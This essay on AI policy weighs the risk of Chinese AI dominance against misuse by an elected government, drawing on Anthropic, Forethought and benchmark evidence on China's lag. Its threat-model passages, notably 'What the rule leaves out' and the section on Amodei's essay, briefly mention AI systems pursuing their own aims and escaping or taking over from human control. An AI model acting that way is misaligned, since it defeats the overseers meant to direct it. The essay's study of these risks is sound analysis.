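# Chinese AI Dominance or Misuse by an Elected Government: How the Two Risks Compare

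## The two risks and a way to compare them

Advanced artificial intelligence could shift power between countries, and between a government and the people it governs. One worry is that an authoritarian state, in practice China, takes the lead in AI and uses it to impose its will on everyone else. Another is that an elected government uses AI against the checks on its power: the courts, legislature, elections, press, and the civil servants and soldiers who can stop a leader by refusing orders. People who work on AI policy disagree about which danger is greater. Guarding fully against both is hard, because some measures that would keep China behind also give more power to an American president.

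One question that brings out the disagreement is whether an AI developer should give a democratic government its strongest models. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has answered yes, with exceptions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and listed the work that Claude already did for the American military and intelligence agencies. He also refused to allow its use for mass surveillance inside the United States or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. The Department of War wanted no such exceptions. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, asked for the model "for all lawful purposes" and rejected the idea that a company could dictate terms (Washington Times, 2026).

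Amodei worries about both risks. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he warned that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders and let a government entrench itself. The same essay argues that democracies should lead the world in AI, because a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. So the dispute is mostly about how large each risk is and how much a given policy would change it.

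The models in question are frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. Building them takes huge amounts of compute, meaning the chips and computing time used to train and run a model. Only a handful of companies face this decision because very few can get enough compute.

How a company releases a model also matters. A developer that keeps the model's parameters (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds) on machines it controls can attach conditions to a contract and enforce some of them. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer can't withhold it from any government. Users can also remove its safeguards, as Anthropic noted in *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China.

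### The steps of each risk

Rival dominance means an authoritarian state using superior AI to impose its will on other countries. Having the best model does not amount to that. For China, the road there has roughly four steps:

1. China is near parity, with models level with the American ones or a little behind.
2. China is ahead, with better models than anyone else.
3. China can coerce others, because its advantage backs threats that even well-armed countries have to give in to.
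4. China dominates for good, or for so long that nobody alive can expect to see the end of it.

The United States and China are arguably near parity in AI already. In May 2026 Anthropic, which counts a lead by the Chinese Communist Party among the greatest threats to a good outcome, estimated that American models were at least several months ahead, but called such estimates uncertain. Any claim that goes beyond near parity needs a separate argument. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, made this point in a reply to Anthropic, ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, calling it "a big leap" from China keeping pace to entrenched repression around the world. Ding's research found that electricity changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Ding grants that AI might spread faster if it speeds up its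 own development, but does not expect this to remove the delay.

The hardest step to establish is that a country ahead in AI could use its lead to coerce others. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out what it would take for superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly every cognitive task, to give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to overpower all opponents. The jump in military capability would have to be very fast, since otherwise other states could keep up or intervene to stop it. It would also have to undermine nuclear retaliation. These conditions are demanding, but perhaps not impossible to meet if advances in AI speed up further advances.

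*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, uses a toy calculation to show how the shape of growth affects a lead. Under ordinary exponential growth, a country with a fixed head start stays ahead by the same ratio. If the growth rate rises over time, so that the size of an economy at time *t* is e^(t²), a country one unit of time ahead is about 20 times larger at t = 1 and about 150 times larger at t = 2. A lead of a few months could therefore matter very little or a great deal, depending on a growth curve that nobody has observed yet.

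China might also come out on top without having the best models. Anthropic argues that a country with slightly weaker models could do so by building them into its economy and security services faster.

Executive misuse means an elected government using AI to weaken or evade its checks. It has steps too:

1. The government uses AI to watch its opponents: rival politicians, journalists, protesters.
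2. It uses AI to get around the courts and the legislature, for example by handing the work of officials who would refuse an unlawful order to software that complies.
3. Its leader carries out a self-coup, an unlawful seizure of extra power by someone who already holds office.
4. The leader's hold on power becomes very hard to reverse, which is what entrenchment means.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a similar path. It runs from surveillance, propaganda and the targeting of opponents to a coup by the executive, and then possibly to indefinite rule. This is possible mainly because loyal AI could replace the people whose cooperation every ruler now needs. As with China, the steps need not happen in this order, and the executive could stage a coup with little warning. The mildest step might even be legal, since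 Amodei points out that American agencies can already buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant.

Each step is worse than the one before it and usually less likely. If each move to the next step had a 50% chance of happening, a country at near parity would have a one-in-eight chance of coming to dominate the world, and a government that already spied on its opponents would have the same chance of becoming entrenched.

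A fair comparison matches outcomes of similar severity. It sets lasting Chinese domination against entrenchment, and a Chinese lead that never turns into coercion against abuses that the courts eventually stop. People who compare a severe outcome with a mild one can agree about every step leading to these outcomes and still talk past each other. Someone who compares lasting Chinese domination with a domestic surveillance programme will conclude that the government should get whatever it asks for, while someone who compares permanent dictatorship in Washington with a small Chinese lead in chatbots will conclude that it should get nothing.

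### The comparison rule

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review, defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. Applied to the supply decision, that gives a simple rule. Supplying the government reduces total harm if

(fall in probability of rival dominance × its harm) > (rise in probability of executive misuse × its harm)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that supplying the government with models cuts the probability of rival dominance from 10% to 7% and raises the probability of entrenched misuse from 5% to 7%, and that the harm of each outcome is scored at 100. Supplying the models then removes 0.03 × 100 = 3 points of expected harm and adds 0.02 × 100 = 2, so the developer should supply them.

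If entrenchment at home is instead twice as bad as domination from abroad, it scores 200. The expected harm from the added risk of entrenchment then doubles to 4, and the developer should refuse. The break-even harm ratio is 1.5 (the 3-point fall in the risk of rival dominance divided by the 2-point rise in the risk of entrenchment). Anyone who accepts these probabilities and still favours supply must believe that entrenchment is less than 1.5 times as bad as rival dominance.

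Small errors in the probabilities matter just as much. If supply lowers the chance of rival dominance by 2 percentage points instead of 3, the break-even ratio drops to 1, and equal harms produce a tie. Nobody can estimate the chance of a self-coup or of Chinese hegemony to the nearest percentage point, so the rule is unlikely to settle the question by itself. But two people who reach opposite answers can use it to find out whether they disagree about the harms, the effect on China or the effect at home.

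The rule compares how much supplying the government changes each probability, not how high each probability is to begin with. In the example, rival dominance starts out twice as likely as entrenched misuse, but this doesn't affect the result. If supply had cut it from 50% to 47%, the gain would still be 3 points. Someone can therefore think Chinese dominance is very likely and still oppose supplying the government, because they think the models would barely affect China's chances but would noticeably help a president who wanted to escape the courts. The starting probabilities matter indirectly, since they limit how far a risk can fall (a 1% risk cannot drop by 3 points) and may be a clue to how easily it can be changed.

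*International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the added part marginal risk, meaning how much releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. For a single company, existing models include its competitors'. Amodei promised that if the department dropped Anthropic, the company would help it move smoothly to another provider. If that provider's models are nearly as good and come without restrictions, one company's refusal changes little about either risk. A refusal by every leading developer at once would change far more, probably lowering the risk of government misuse and raising the risk of Chinese dominance.

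The answer also need not be the same for every use of a model. Finding weaknesses in a foreign military's networks plausibly does a lot to hold off a rival and less to threaten the opposition at home, while sifting through Americans' location records does roughly the reverse. Seen this way, the two exceptions that Anthropic insisted on are an attempt to keep most of the gain and shed part of the cost. (The match is imperfect. Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons rested partly on their being too unreliable for now.)

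A fuller calculation would also include each milder step. The invented numbers, with equal harms, gave a net gain of 1. If supply also raises by 20 percentage points the chance that the government spies on its opponents but goes no further, and that harm is scored at 5, the added expected harm is 0.20 × 5 = 1, which cancels the gain. The calculation would also need to include milder steps on China's side, which would count in favor of supply.

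### What the rule leaves out

The most obvious omission is loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of every human who is supposed to direct them. Including it would require a third term. In the example with equal harms, a rise of just one percentage point in the chance of an equally bad loss of control cancels the net gain.

Even the direction of that change is disputed. Anthropic argues that a close race tempts companies and governments to skimp on safety, so a comfortable American lead would help. Katzke and Futerman reply that trying to win such a race diverts resources from research on control, and that control would be hardest during the sudden leap needed for a decisive advantage.

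Katzke and Futerman give a hypothetical example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build one, with a result it considers as bad as losing control. A state that cares only about its survival would go ahead. The example leaves out misuse at home, which the paper treats elsewhere as a separate danger. If misuse were equally harmful and added more than 10 percentage points to the risk of going ahead, the state should hold back.

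Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs all of these outcomes for an actual proposal to merge Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches humans at almost all cognitive tasks) into one project. Forethought expected the merger to concentrate power. It could not tell whether the merger would make the United States more or less likely to reach AGI before China, or whether it would make AI takeover more or less likely. Its best guess, held with little confidence, was that merging would do more harm than good because of the concentration of power.

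The rule also wrongly treats rival dominance and executive misuse as independent. As Katzke and Futerman argue, an AI that could overpower foreign armies would give the few people who controlled it the same advantage over everyone else in their own country. A big gain against a rival is therefore likely to come with a big risk of misuse at home, unless something other than the technology restrains those people. Rivalry also raises the risk of misuse directly. Forethought expects competition to push armed forces to adopt AI before adequate safeguards exist.

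The harms also depend on each other. Amodei argues that if AI makes repression deeper and perhaps permanent, it matters more that the strongest countries are democracies. This raises the harm score for rival dominance. Forethought points out that a coup in the country leading in AI could end with its organisers controlling the rest of the world. So the further supply puts the United States ahead, the worse an American self-coup would be.

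That second effect can be strong. In the invented example, if supply raises the harm of entrenched misuse from 100 to 115 as well as its probability from 5% to 7%, expected harm from misuse rises from 5 to 8.05. That increase of just over 3 is enough to cancel the gain. The levels do matter in this case, because the greater harm applies to the whole 7% and not only to the 2 points that supply added.

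## Anthropic's reasons for ranking the Chinese Communist Party first

Amodei set out his reasons for fearing China most in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described as a sequel to *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on the benefits of AI. He asks readers to imagine that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appears around 2027, with 50 million inhabitants, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. Among his worries are that the geniuses could have dangerous aims of their own, and that somebody could use obedient ones to seize power. His ranking comes from the second worry.

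Amodei thinks large, established actors are the most likely to try to seize power. A small terrorist group can do enormous damage with a weapon that is hard to defend against, but seizing power requires overcoming everyone else. He therefore looks first at actors that are already strong or close to the technology.

### From four tools to a ranking

Like Forethought, Amodei expects AI to free rulers from depending on people who might refuse their orders, and he names four tools that could do it. Millions of autonomous armed drones could defeat foreign armies and follow every citizen at home. AI surveillance could break into computers everywhere, read what it found and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so outright. A personal AI that has learned about its user for years could deliver propaganda. A "virtual Bismarck" could give strategic advice,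 including on how best to use the other three tools.

The same tools could give one country power over the rest, and he is not confident that nuclear weapons would deter it. He also expects each generation of AI to help build the next, so a country that is ahead when this process takes hold may become very hard to catch. He wants to make sure that country is not authoritarian.

To decide whom to fear, Amodei uses three criteria: access to AI, existing political power and a history of repression. His list, in order of severity, is:

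1. **The Chinese Communist Party.** China is second to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake it. Its government is autocratic and already runs a high-tech surveillance state.
2. **Democracies that are competitive in AI.** They have safeguards against turning soldiers and spies on their own citizens. American examples are the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the use of troops as police. But AI tools need very few operators, so a government might get around these safeguards.
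3. **Other autocracies with large datacenters.** Most of them can't build frontier models, but they could seize a foreign company's datacenter and run models on it.
4. **AI companies.** They have the models and the expertise, and some could influence hundreds of millions of users. They lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

Second place is a high ranking for governments that Anthropic supplies. Amodei concludes that democracies should have AI weapons and intelligence tools, but "carefully and within limits". He compares democracies to an immune system, which the body needs to fight infection but which sometimes attacks the body itself. The comparison explains why he would neither refuse the government nor give it everything it wants, but it doesn't help much in deciding where to set the limits.

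Amodei argues that democracies should be able to use AI for national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He thinks this rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda completely. He would allow autonomous weapons and AI strategic advice, with safeguards, because they have legitimate uses. His main fear is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

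The rule is stricter than American law in at least one respect. Amodei thinks the government could probably record every public conversation without violating the Constitution, and AI could then use the recordings to work out most citizens' loyalties. But the rule gives the least guidance on drone armies, which would be among the most useful tools in a self-coup. Someone other than the executive must also apply the rule, since a president who wanted to misuse AI would be unlikely to agree that he was starting to resemble the Chinese government. Amodei suggests that other branches of government may need to help with oversight.

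### The argument in 2024

Much of this reasoning predates the 2026 essay. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, scale up AI quickly and keep chips away from its adversaries. The coalition would use military superiority to put pressure on other countries and offer a share of AI's benefits to those that supported it. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would do better to take the offer than to compete. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Amodei called this the "entente" strategy and credited it to a draft from the RAND Corporation, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

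Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a starker case a few months earlier in *Situational Awareness*. He expected a lead of a year or two in superintelligence to be militarily decisive. He thought China could catch up by building power plants and datacenters faster and by stealing American algorithms. He also argued that a dictator with perfectly obedient robot police would no longer have to fear coups or uprisings and might never lose power.

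Aschenbrenner also saw a lead as a safety margin. With a lead of two years rather than two months, a country could stop for six months to make sure that it could control its systems. He trusted democracies with this lead because they can correct their mistakes, and said his worry was not just that "our values are better". But he admitted that anyone who held such power would be terribly tempted to crush opposition with it, and he offered little against this beyond the hope that Americans would follow the wisdom of the Constitution's framers. This is a serious gap in his argument, because a president who gave in to the temptation would destroy the ability to correct mistakes that made an American lead preferable.

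Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, replied to the entente strategy in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He called the race to AGI a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. He argued that both sides lose if either one builds AGI, because it will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. If he is right, it hardly matters whether the Chinese or the US government is ranked as more dangerous.

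Tegmark proposed instead that both countries develop "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that do specific jobs, and hold back AGI until its developers could give quantitative safety guarantees. Regulators already ask jet engine makers for such guarantees. He expected each country to adopt these standards out of self-interest, as it had for drugs and aircraft.

A reader commenting on *The Hopium Wars* said the crux is whether loss of control is a greater danger than more or less eternal authoritarianism. Amodei takes loss of control seriously but denies that theory alone shows it is inevitable, or even probable. He also thinks AI development can't be stopped, because authoritarian countries would continue if democracies stopped. He would instead deny China chips for a few years and let democratic countries use some of the time gained to build AI more carefully. This partly answers Tegmark,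 but only if the leading companies actually slow down.

### How developers make the case now

American AI companies still talk a lot about China but disagree about what to do. Anthropic's *2028* argues that responsibility for advanced AI "should rest with democratically elected governments, not authoritarian regimes". In July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was also presenting AI as a contest between democracies and authoritarians (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch*), while Anthropic pushed for tighter controls on chip exports.

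By October, Altman's differences with Anthropic were clearer. Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese digest of an interview he gave to Politico, reports that he wanted an American lead but objected to chip controls that benefit only Americans. He doubted that blocking hardware could solve the problem for long, since models can travel over a network. He saw two ways for AI to go wrong: loss of control, and too much power concentrated in the name of safety. He considered it an unacceptable trade for one San Francisco laboratory to control the technology and hand out its benefits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) likewise describes competition as a protection against concentrated power, and it also describes a growing national interest in having the most capable systems.

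Other suppliers are blunter. Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, has said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia do. According to Transformer, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers want, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world and calls export controls "misguided". Companies that want America to beat China can therefore still disagree about whether to sell China chips.

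### Testing the ranking

Amodei gives no probabilities, and says that nothing in the essay is meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood". He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first partly because of how bad its rule could be and partly because China is the country most likely to overtake the United States, so it is unclear whether "severity" covers only harm or also probability.

Decisions about supplying the American government depend on the size of the gap between first and second place, as well as the order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expected harm from China is 10 and the expected harm from the American government is 1. A policy that cuts the harm from China by a tenth is worth having unless it at least doubles the harm from the American government. If the American figure is 9, a rise of just one-ninth cancels the same gain. Both pairs of numbers fit Amodei's ranking,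 but they could easily lead to opposite decisions.

The three criteria also don't obviously put China first. The United States has the best AI, as Amodei says, and is probably the most powerful state in the world. China therefore ranks higher almost entirely because of its record of repression and its present autocratic government. Amodei doesn't give the criteria weights, but he explains that China is the country that most combines AI ability, autocracy and a surveillance state.

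It is sensible to consider the safeguards a government has now, but they can change. Amodei writes that some are "already gradually eroding in some democracies". Whether that threatens his ranking depends on how soon very powerful AI arrives. In January 2026 he thought it might be only one or two years away, in which case today's governments matter most. Ding is much more sceptical. He has heard since 2017 that AGI is two years away, and he thinks AI may take ten years or more to affect national power.

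Americans will elect a president three times in the next ten years. Elections are a reason to trust the United States more than China, because voters can remove a bad government, but they also mean nobody knows who will control the systems that companies supply now. If the chance of a president entrenching himself were 5% per term (another invented number), it would be about 14% over three terms. China's government could also change for the better, but its citizens have no comparable way to make that happen.

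Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* makes a different objection to the repression criterion, arguing that "autocratic" describes how a government treats its own people, while other countries should care whether it is aggressive. By that measure, the article considers the United States far more dangerous than China, citing its invasions, its overthrow of foreign governments and its threat to seize Greenland.

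This is a good objection to using domestic repression as the main evidence for the danger of rival dominance, but it doesn't show that China is harmless abroad. China's stated aim of taking Taiwan, which Aschenbrenner cites and Current Affairs doesn't discuss, is evidence of an outward threat. Amodei could also reply that repression inside China is terrible in itself. But supplying the Pentagon would do little for people in China unless a democratic coalition became strong enough to limit their government's repression, as he hopes.

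Even if the ranking is right, Anthropic shouldn't necessarily put most of its effort into China, because that depends on how much it can change each risk. The company can write conditions into a contract with the American government, at least until the government finds another supplier, but it can't do so with the Chinese Communist Party.

Anthropic has some influence over how far China advances in AI. It can lobby for chip controls, protect its models from theft and supply American agencies. Only supplying agencies directly gives new capabilities to the second actor on Amodei's list. Chip controls help a president who wants power over Americans much less, and better security hardly helps him at all. Security is also important because Aschenbrenner expected the United States to lose its whole advantage in algorithms to theft.

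The ranking is therefore a stronger argument for chip controls and secure laboratories than for supplying AI to the Department of War. Amodei calls blocking China's access to chips and chip-making tools perhaps the most important single action available. His case for supplying the department also depends on the premise that, at some level, the only way to answer autocratic threats is to match and outclass them militarily.

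### Who profits from the China argument

Companies that warn about China often have something to sell. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The contractors Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China and won large Pentagon contracts.

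The argument has been just as useful against regulation. In 2024 California considered a bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz bankrolled a website which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Aschenbrenner, who had called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy, started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and datacenters. By Transformer's account it now manages over $1.5 billion. (Transformer discloses that its own main funder has close links with Anthropic, which would if anything be a reason to go easy on the company.)

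Critics make the same charge against Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he says but argues that his proposals for slowing AI development "all benefit Anthropic", partly because they would make rivals adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf is criticising the slowdown plan, which includes coordination with China, not the ranking of threats. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, accuses Anthropic of using real geopolitical risks to justify rules that would entrench its dominance. Ding writes in ChinAI that many of the people best qualified to criticise Anthropic's claims about China now work at the company or hope to.

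The usual reply is that Anthropic has also asked for policies that hurt its own business. Export controls are a weak example, because they reduce Nvidia's sales and hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, while Anthropic itself doesn't sell chips. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in early 2025, Amodei wrote that the controls had become "even more existentially important", a line ChinaTalk quoted when it interviewed him. Fear of either dictatorship or competition could explain that statement. Amodei did disagree publicly with the administration about export controls and regulation, and people warned him that the company might suffer for it. But he also reports that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold that year.

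Regulation is a somewhat better example of sacrifice. Amodei points out that two state transparency laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. They burden Anthropic but not small startups, so they are poorly suited to entrenching a large company. Karpf's point still applies, since rules are less of a burden for a company that already follows them. The best evidence is probably Anthropic's refusal to drop its exceptions on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which put its business with the Department of War at risk.

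None of this makes the ranking wrong, but it limits how much Anthropic's endorsement should count as evidence for it. Suppose a company in its position would make the China argument 95% of the time if the argument were true and 80% of the time if it were false. The company would then be about 1.2 times as likely to make the argument if it were true, so hearing it should raise someone's confidence from 50% to only about 54%.

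Claims that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Amodei names AI companies as a threat and warns that democratic governments, some of them his customers, could use AI against their own citizens. Even these claims partly serve his interest, since a reputation for candour also helps a company. By this standard, his testimony is better evidence for the danger from democratic governments, which he ranks second, than for the danger from the Chinese Communist Party, which he ranks first.

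## Anthropic's 2028 scenarios and the odds that China catches up

Amodei ranks China first partly because he thinks it is the country most likely to overtake the United States. His company, Anthropic, makes its most detailed case about that danger in the *2028* paper of May 2026. The paper describes two possible worlds in 2028, when Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived.

In the better scenario, Washington has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. When an American company makes a major advance, China doesn't match it until 2029 or 2030. In the worse scenario, Washington has done little and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces, and by selling cheap AI abroad.

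The paper's introduction makes the worse world sound more alarming than the full description does. In the introduction, Chinese companies end up "catching up to the frontier and even overtaking America". In the full description, they never overtake American companies, and China doesn't have the best models in either scenario. In the worse world, China gets only as far as near parity, which is one of the four steps to rival dominance and roughly where China is today.

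Anthropic's bad scenario is close to a continuation of the present. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. The good scenario's lead of 12 to 24 months would be about 1.7 to 3.4 times the average.

Anthropic gives no probability for either scenario or for a Chinese lead. The closest it comes is to say that China would have had everything it needed to match or surpass American AI if its access to American chips had not been limited. Most of the paper's evidence suggests that China will struggle to overtake America. Even the introduction says that limits on China's chip supply have been "incredibly successful" and that America competes from a position of great strength. So on this question, the paper does include the kind of contradictory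 evidence that ChinAI accuses Anthropic of being unwilling to consider.

### The chip shortage and the ways around it

The best reason to doubt that China will take the lead is its shortage of chips. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures come from an analysis of the two companies' roadmaps, so they depend on both companies following their plans. The percentage would halve if Nvidia doubled its output while Huawei's stayed flat, so the fall doesn't mean that Huawei will make fewer chips.

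Both figures compare one company with another, so they leave out other Chinese chipmakers and the chips that Google and Amazon design. For the countries as a whole, Anthropic cites a study which estimates that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington strengthens its restrictions. That ratio is much smaller than Nvidia's 50 to 1 over Huawei, presumably because Chinese companies also use foreign chips.

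Anthropic expects this advantage to compound. Better algorithms can help developers do more with a limited supply of chips, but researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to those algorithms. As models do more of the research, extra compute should lead to even more discoveries.

The spending gap between individual companies is already large. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. (Neither is a giant like Alibaba or ByteDance, so this comparison probably exaggerates the gap between the countries.)

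Anthropic says Chinese companies have stayed so close partly because of smuggling. It cites federal charges against a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The charges are unproven, but there is other evidence of smuggling on this scale. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. The two sums may overlap.

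Chinese companies can also rent access to chips they can't import. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian datacenters. Current export controls don't prohibit this because they cover the sale of a chip but not its use from another country.

The remaining shortcut is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. Anthropic says Chinese labs have created thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping this, but it also cites a former ByteDance researcher who said Chinese labs use distillation to avoid building their own supplies of training data.

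Nobody outside the labs knows how much distillation helps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) tried to estimate when Chinese labs began large-scale distillation by looking for an unnatural speedup in their progress. On one popular index, Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025. But scaling01 admits that there are several other possible explanations, such as that catching up is easier than leading, or that the two Chinese labs that stood out were lucky.

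If distillation explains much of China's progress, China's closeness to the frontier is weaker evidence that it could take the lead. A lab can stay close behind a better model by learning from it, but would need some other source of progress to overtake it.

### How far behind is China?

Estimates of the gap vary widely, even for a single model. In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American AI leaders and policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

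The usual way to measure the gap is to check how long ago an American model first reached the same score. scaling01 did this for Kimi K3 on two indexes. Sebastian Raschka did it on a third in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

| Index | Kimi K3's lag | Calculated by |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | scaling01 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 95 days, or about 3 months | Raschka |
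| Epoch Capabilities Index (preliminary) | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |

A small part of the difference arises because Raschka counts from the day anyone could download the model, which was later than the announcement. Most of it probably comes from which skills the indexes weight most heavily. Kimi K3 is good at short coding problems and tasks in which a model works as an agent, and these made up 58% of the weight in the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

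Epoch calculates the weights by estimating how hard each test is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. It then finds the single level of ability that best predicts all of a model's scores. Weak results on hard tests therefore lower a model's overall score. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Kimi K3 still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

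The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a similar method, which treats models like students and tasks like exam questions. A model with ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so it has a 50% chance when the two are equal.

In the spring of 2026, CAISI (2026) applied this to DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, and found it about eight months behind. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 12 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

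DeepSeek's own results put the same model only about two months behind. The two sets of results differ mainly in the choice of tests. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public. DeepSeek's model nearly matched GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics, but on a private test of translating programs between programming languages, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found the same pattern. Open-weight models were eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones. Developers can train for public tests on purpose, or the questions can end up in the training data by accident. Either would make private tests the better guide.

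They don't always show a large gap, though. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 came second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a test of office work with a fully private set of tasks. Kimi K3 scored 1543 and Fable 5 scored 1574 on an Elo scale, the kind used to rank chess players. By the usual Elo formula, Fable 5 would win about 54% of their head-to-head comparisons. Kimi K3's score is hard to explain as training for the test, so at least some of its progress was real.

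In the latest comparison, from 3 December 2026, Raschka found that Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on the Progress Index, while the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days before the comparison. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until the next strong Chinese release. A measurement taken just after a Chinese launch therefore makes China look closer than one taken just before.

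Averages avoid this problem. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the gap at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. The lag is longer on hacking, at six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

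Even the averages are imprecise. Epoch gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with a likely range of 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, with a range of 155.4 to 165.8, so the ranges overlap.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is also an imperfect measure of the gap between China and America. The best open-weight models are Chinese, but Anthropic says Chinese labs are starting to keep their best models to themselves. If so, a comparison that counts only China's open-weight models will make China look further behind than it is.

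### Models nobody outside can test

Every figure so far leaves out unreleased models, which could change the results considerably. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and selected partners received it on 7 April. Most people got a model with a similar score only when Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Counting only generally available models would therefore date this level of ability 105 days late.

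Chinese labs may have hidden models too, but scaling01 thinks American labs were holding back more, and that more thorough safety testing in America could add about a month to the true gap. In July, scaling01 presumed that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had finished training and predicted they would be so much better that they would end talk of China catching up.

That prediction has done badly so far, at least on the Progress Index. Fable 5.1 came out at the start of September, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched its score about two months later. American labs may now have even stronger unreleased models, which public scores can't rule out. But the same was true in July, and the hidden advantage didn't last long after the model's release.

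Based on the evidence, China's public models seem to be three to eight months behind American ones. The lag is probably closer to three months for everyday work and closer to eight for hard, unfamiliar problems. Counting unreleased models probably adds a few months. The true gap could therefore be close to the 12 months at which Anthropic's good scenario begins, or only three months.

### How China could take the lead anyway

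The strongest argument for a future Chinese lead is that chips are almost the only thing China lacks. Anthropic concedes that China has world-class researchers, plenty of data, and abundant, cheap energy. Chinese labs have stayed within months of the frontier despite having much less compute. If China learned to make enough good chips, or if the US let it buy them, it might have everything it needs to take the lead.

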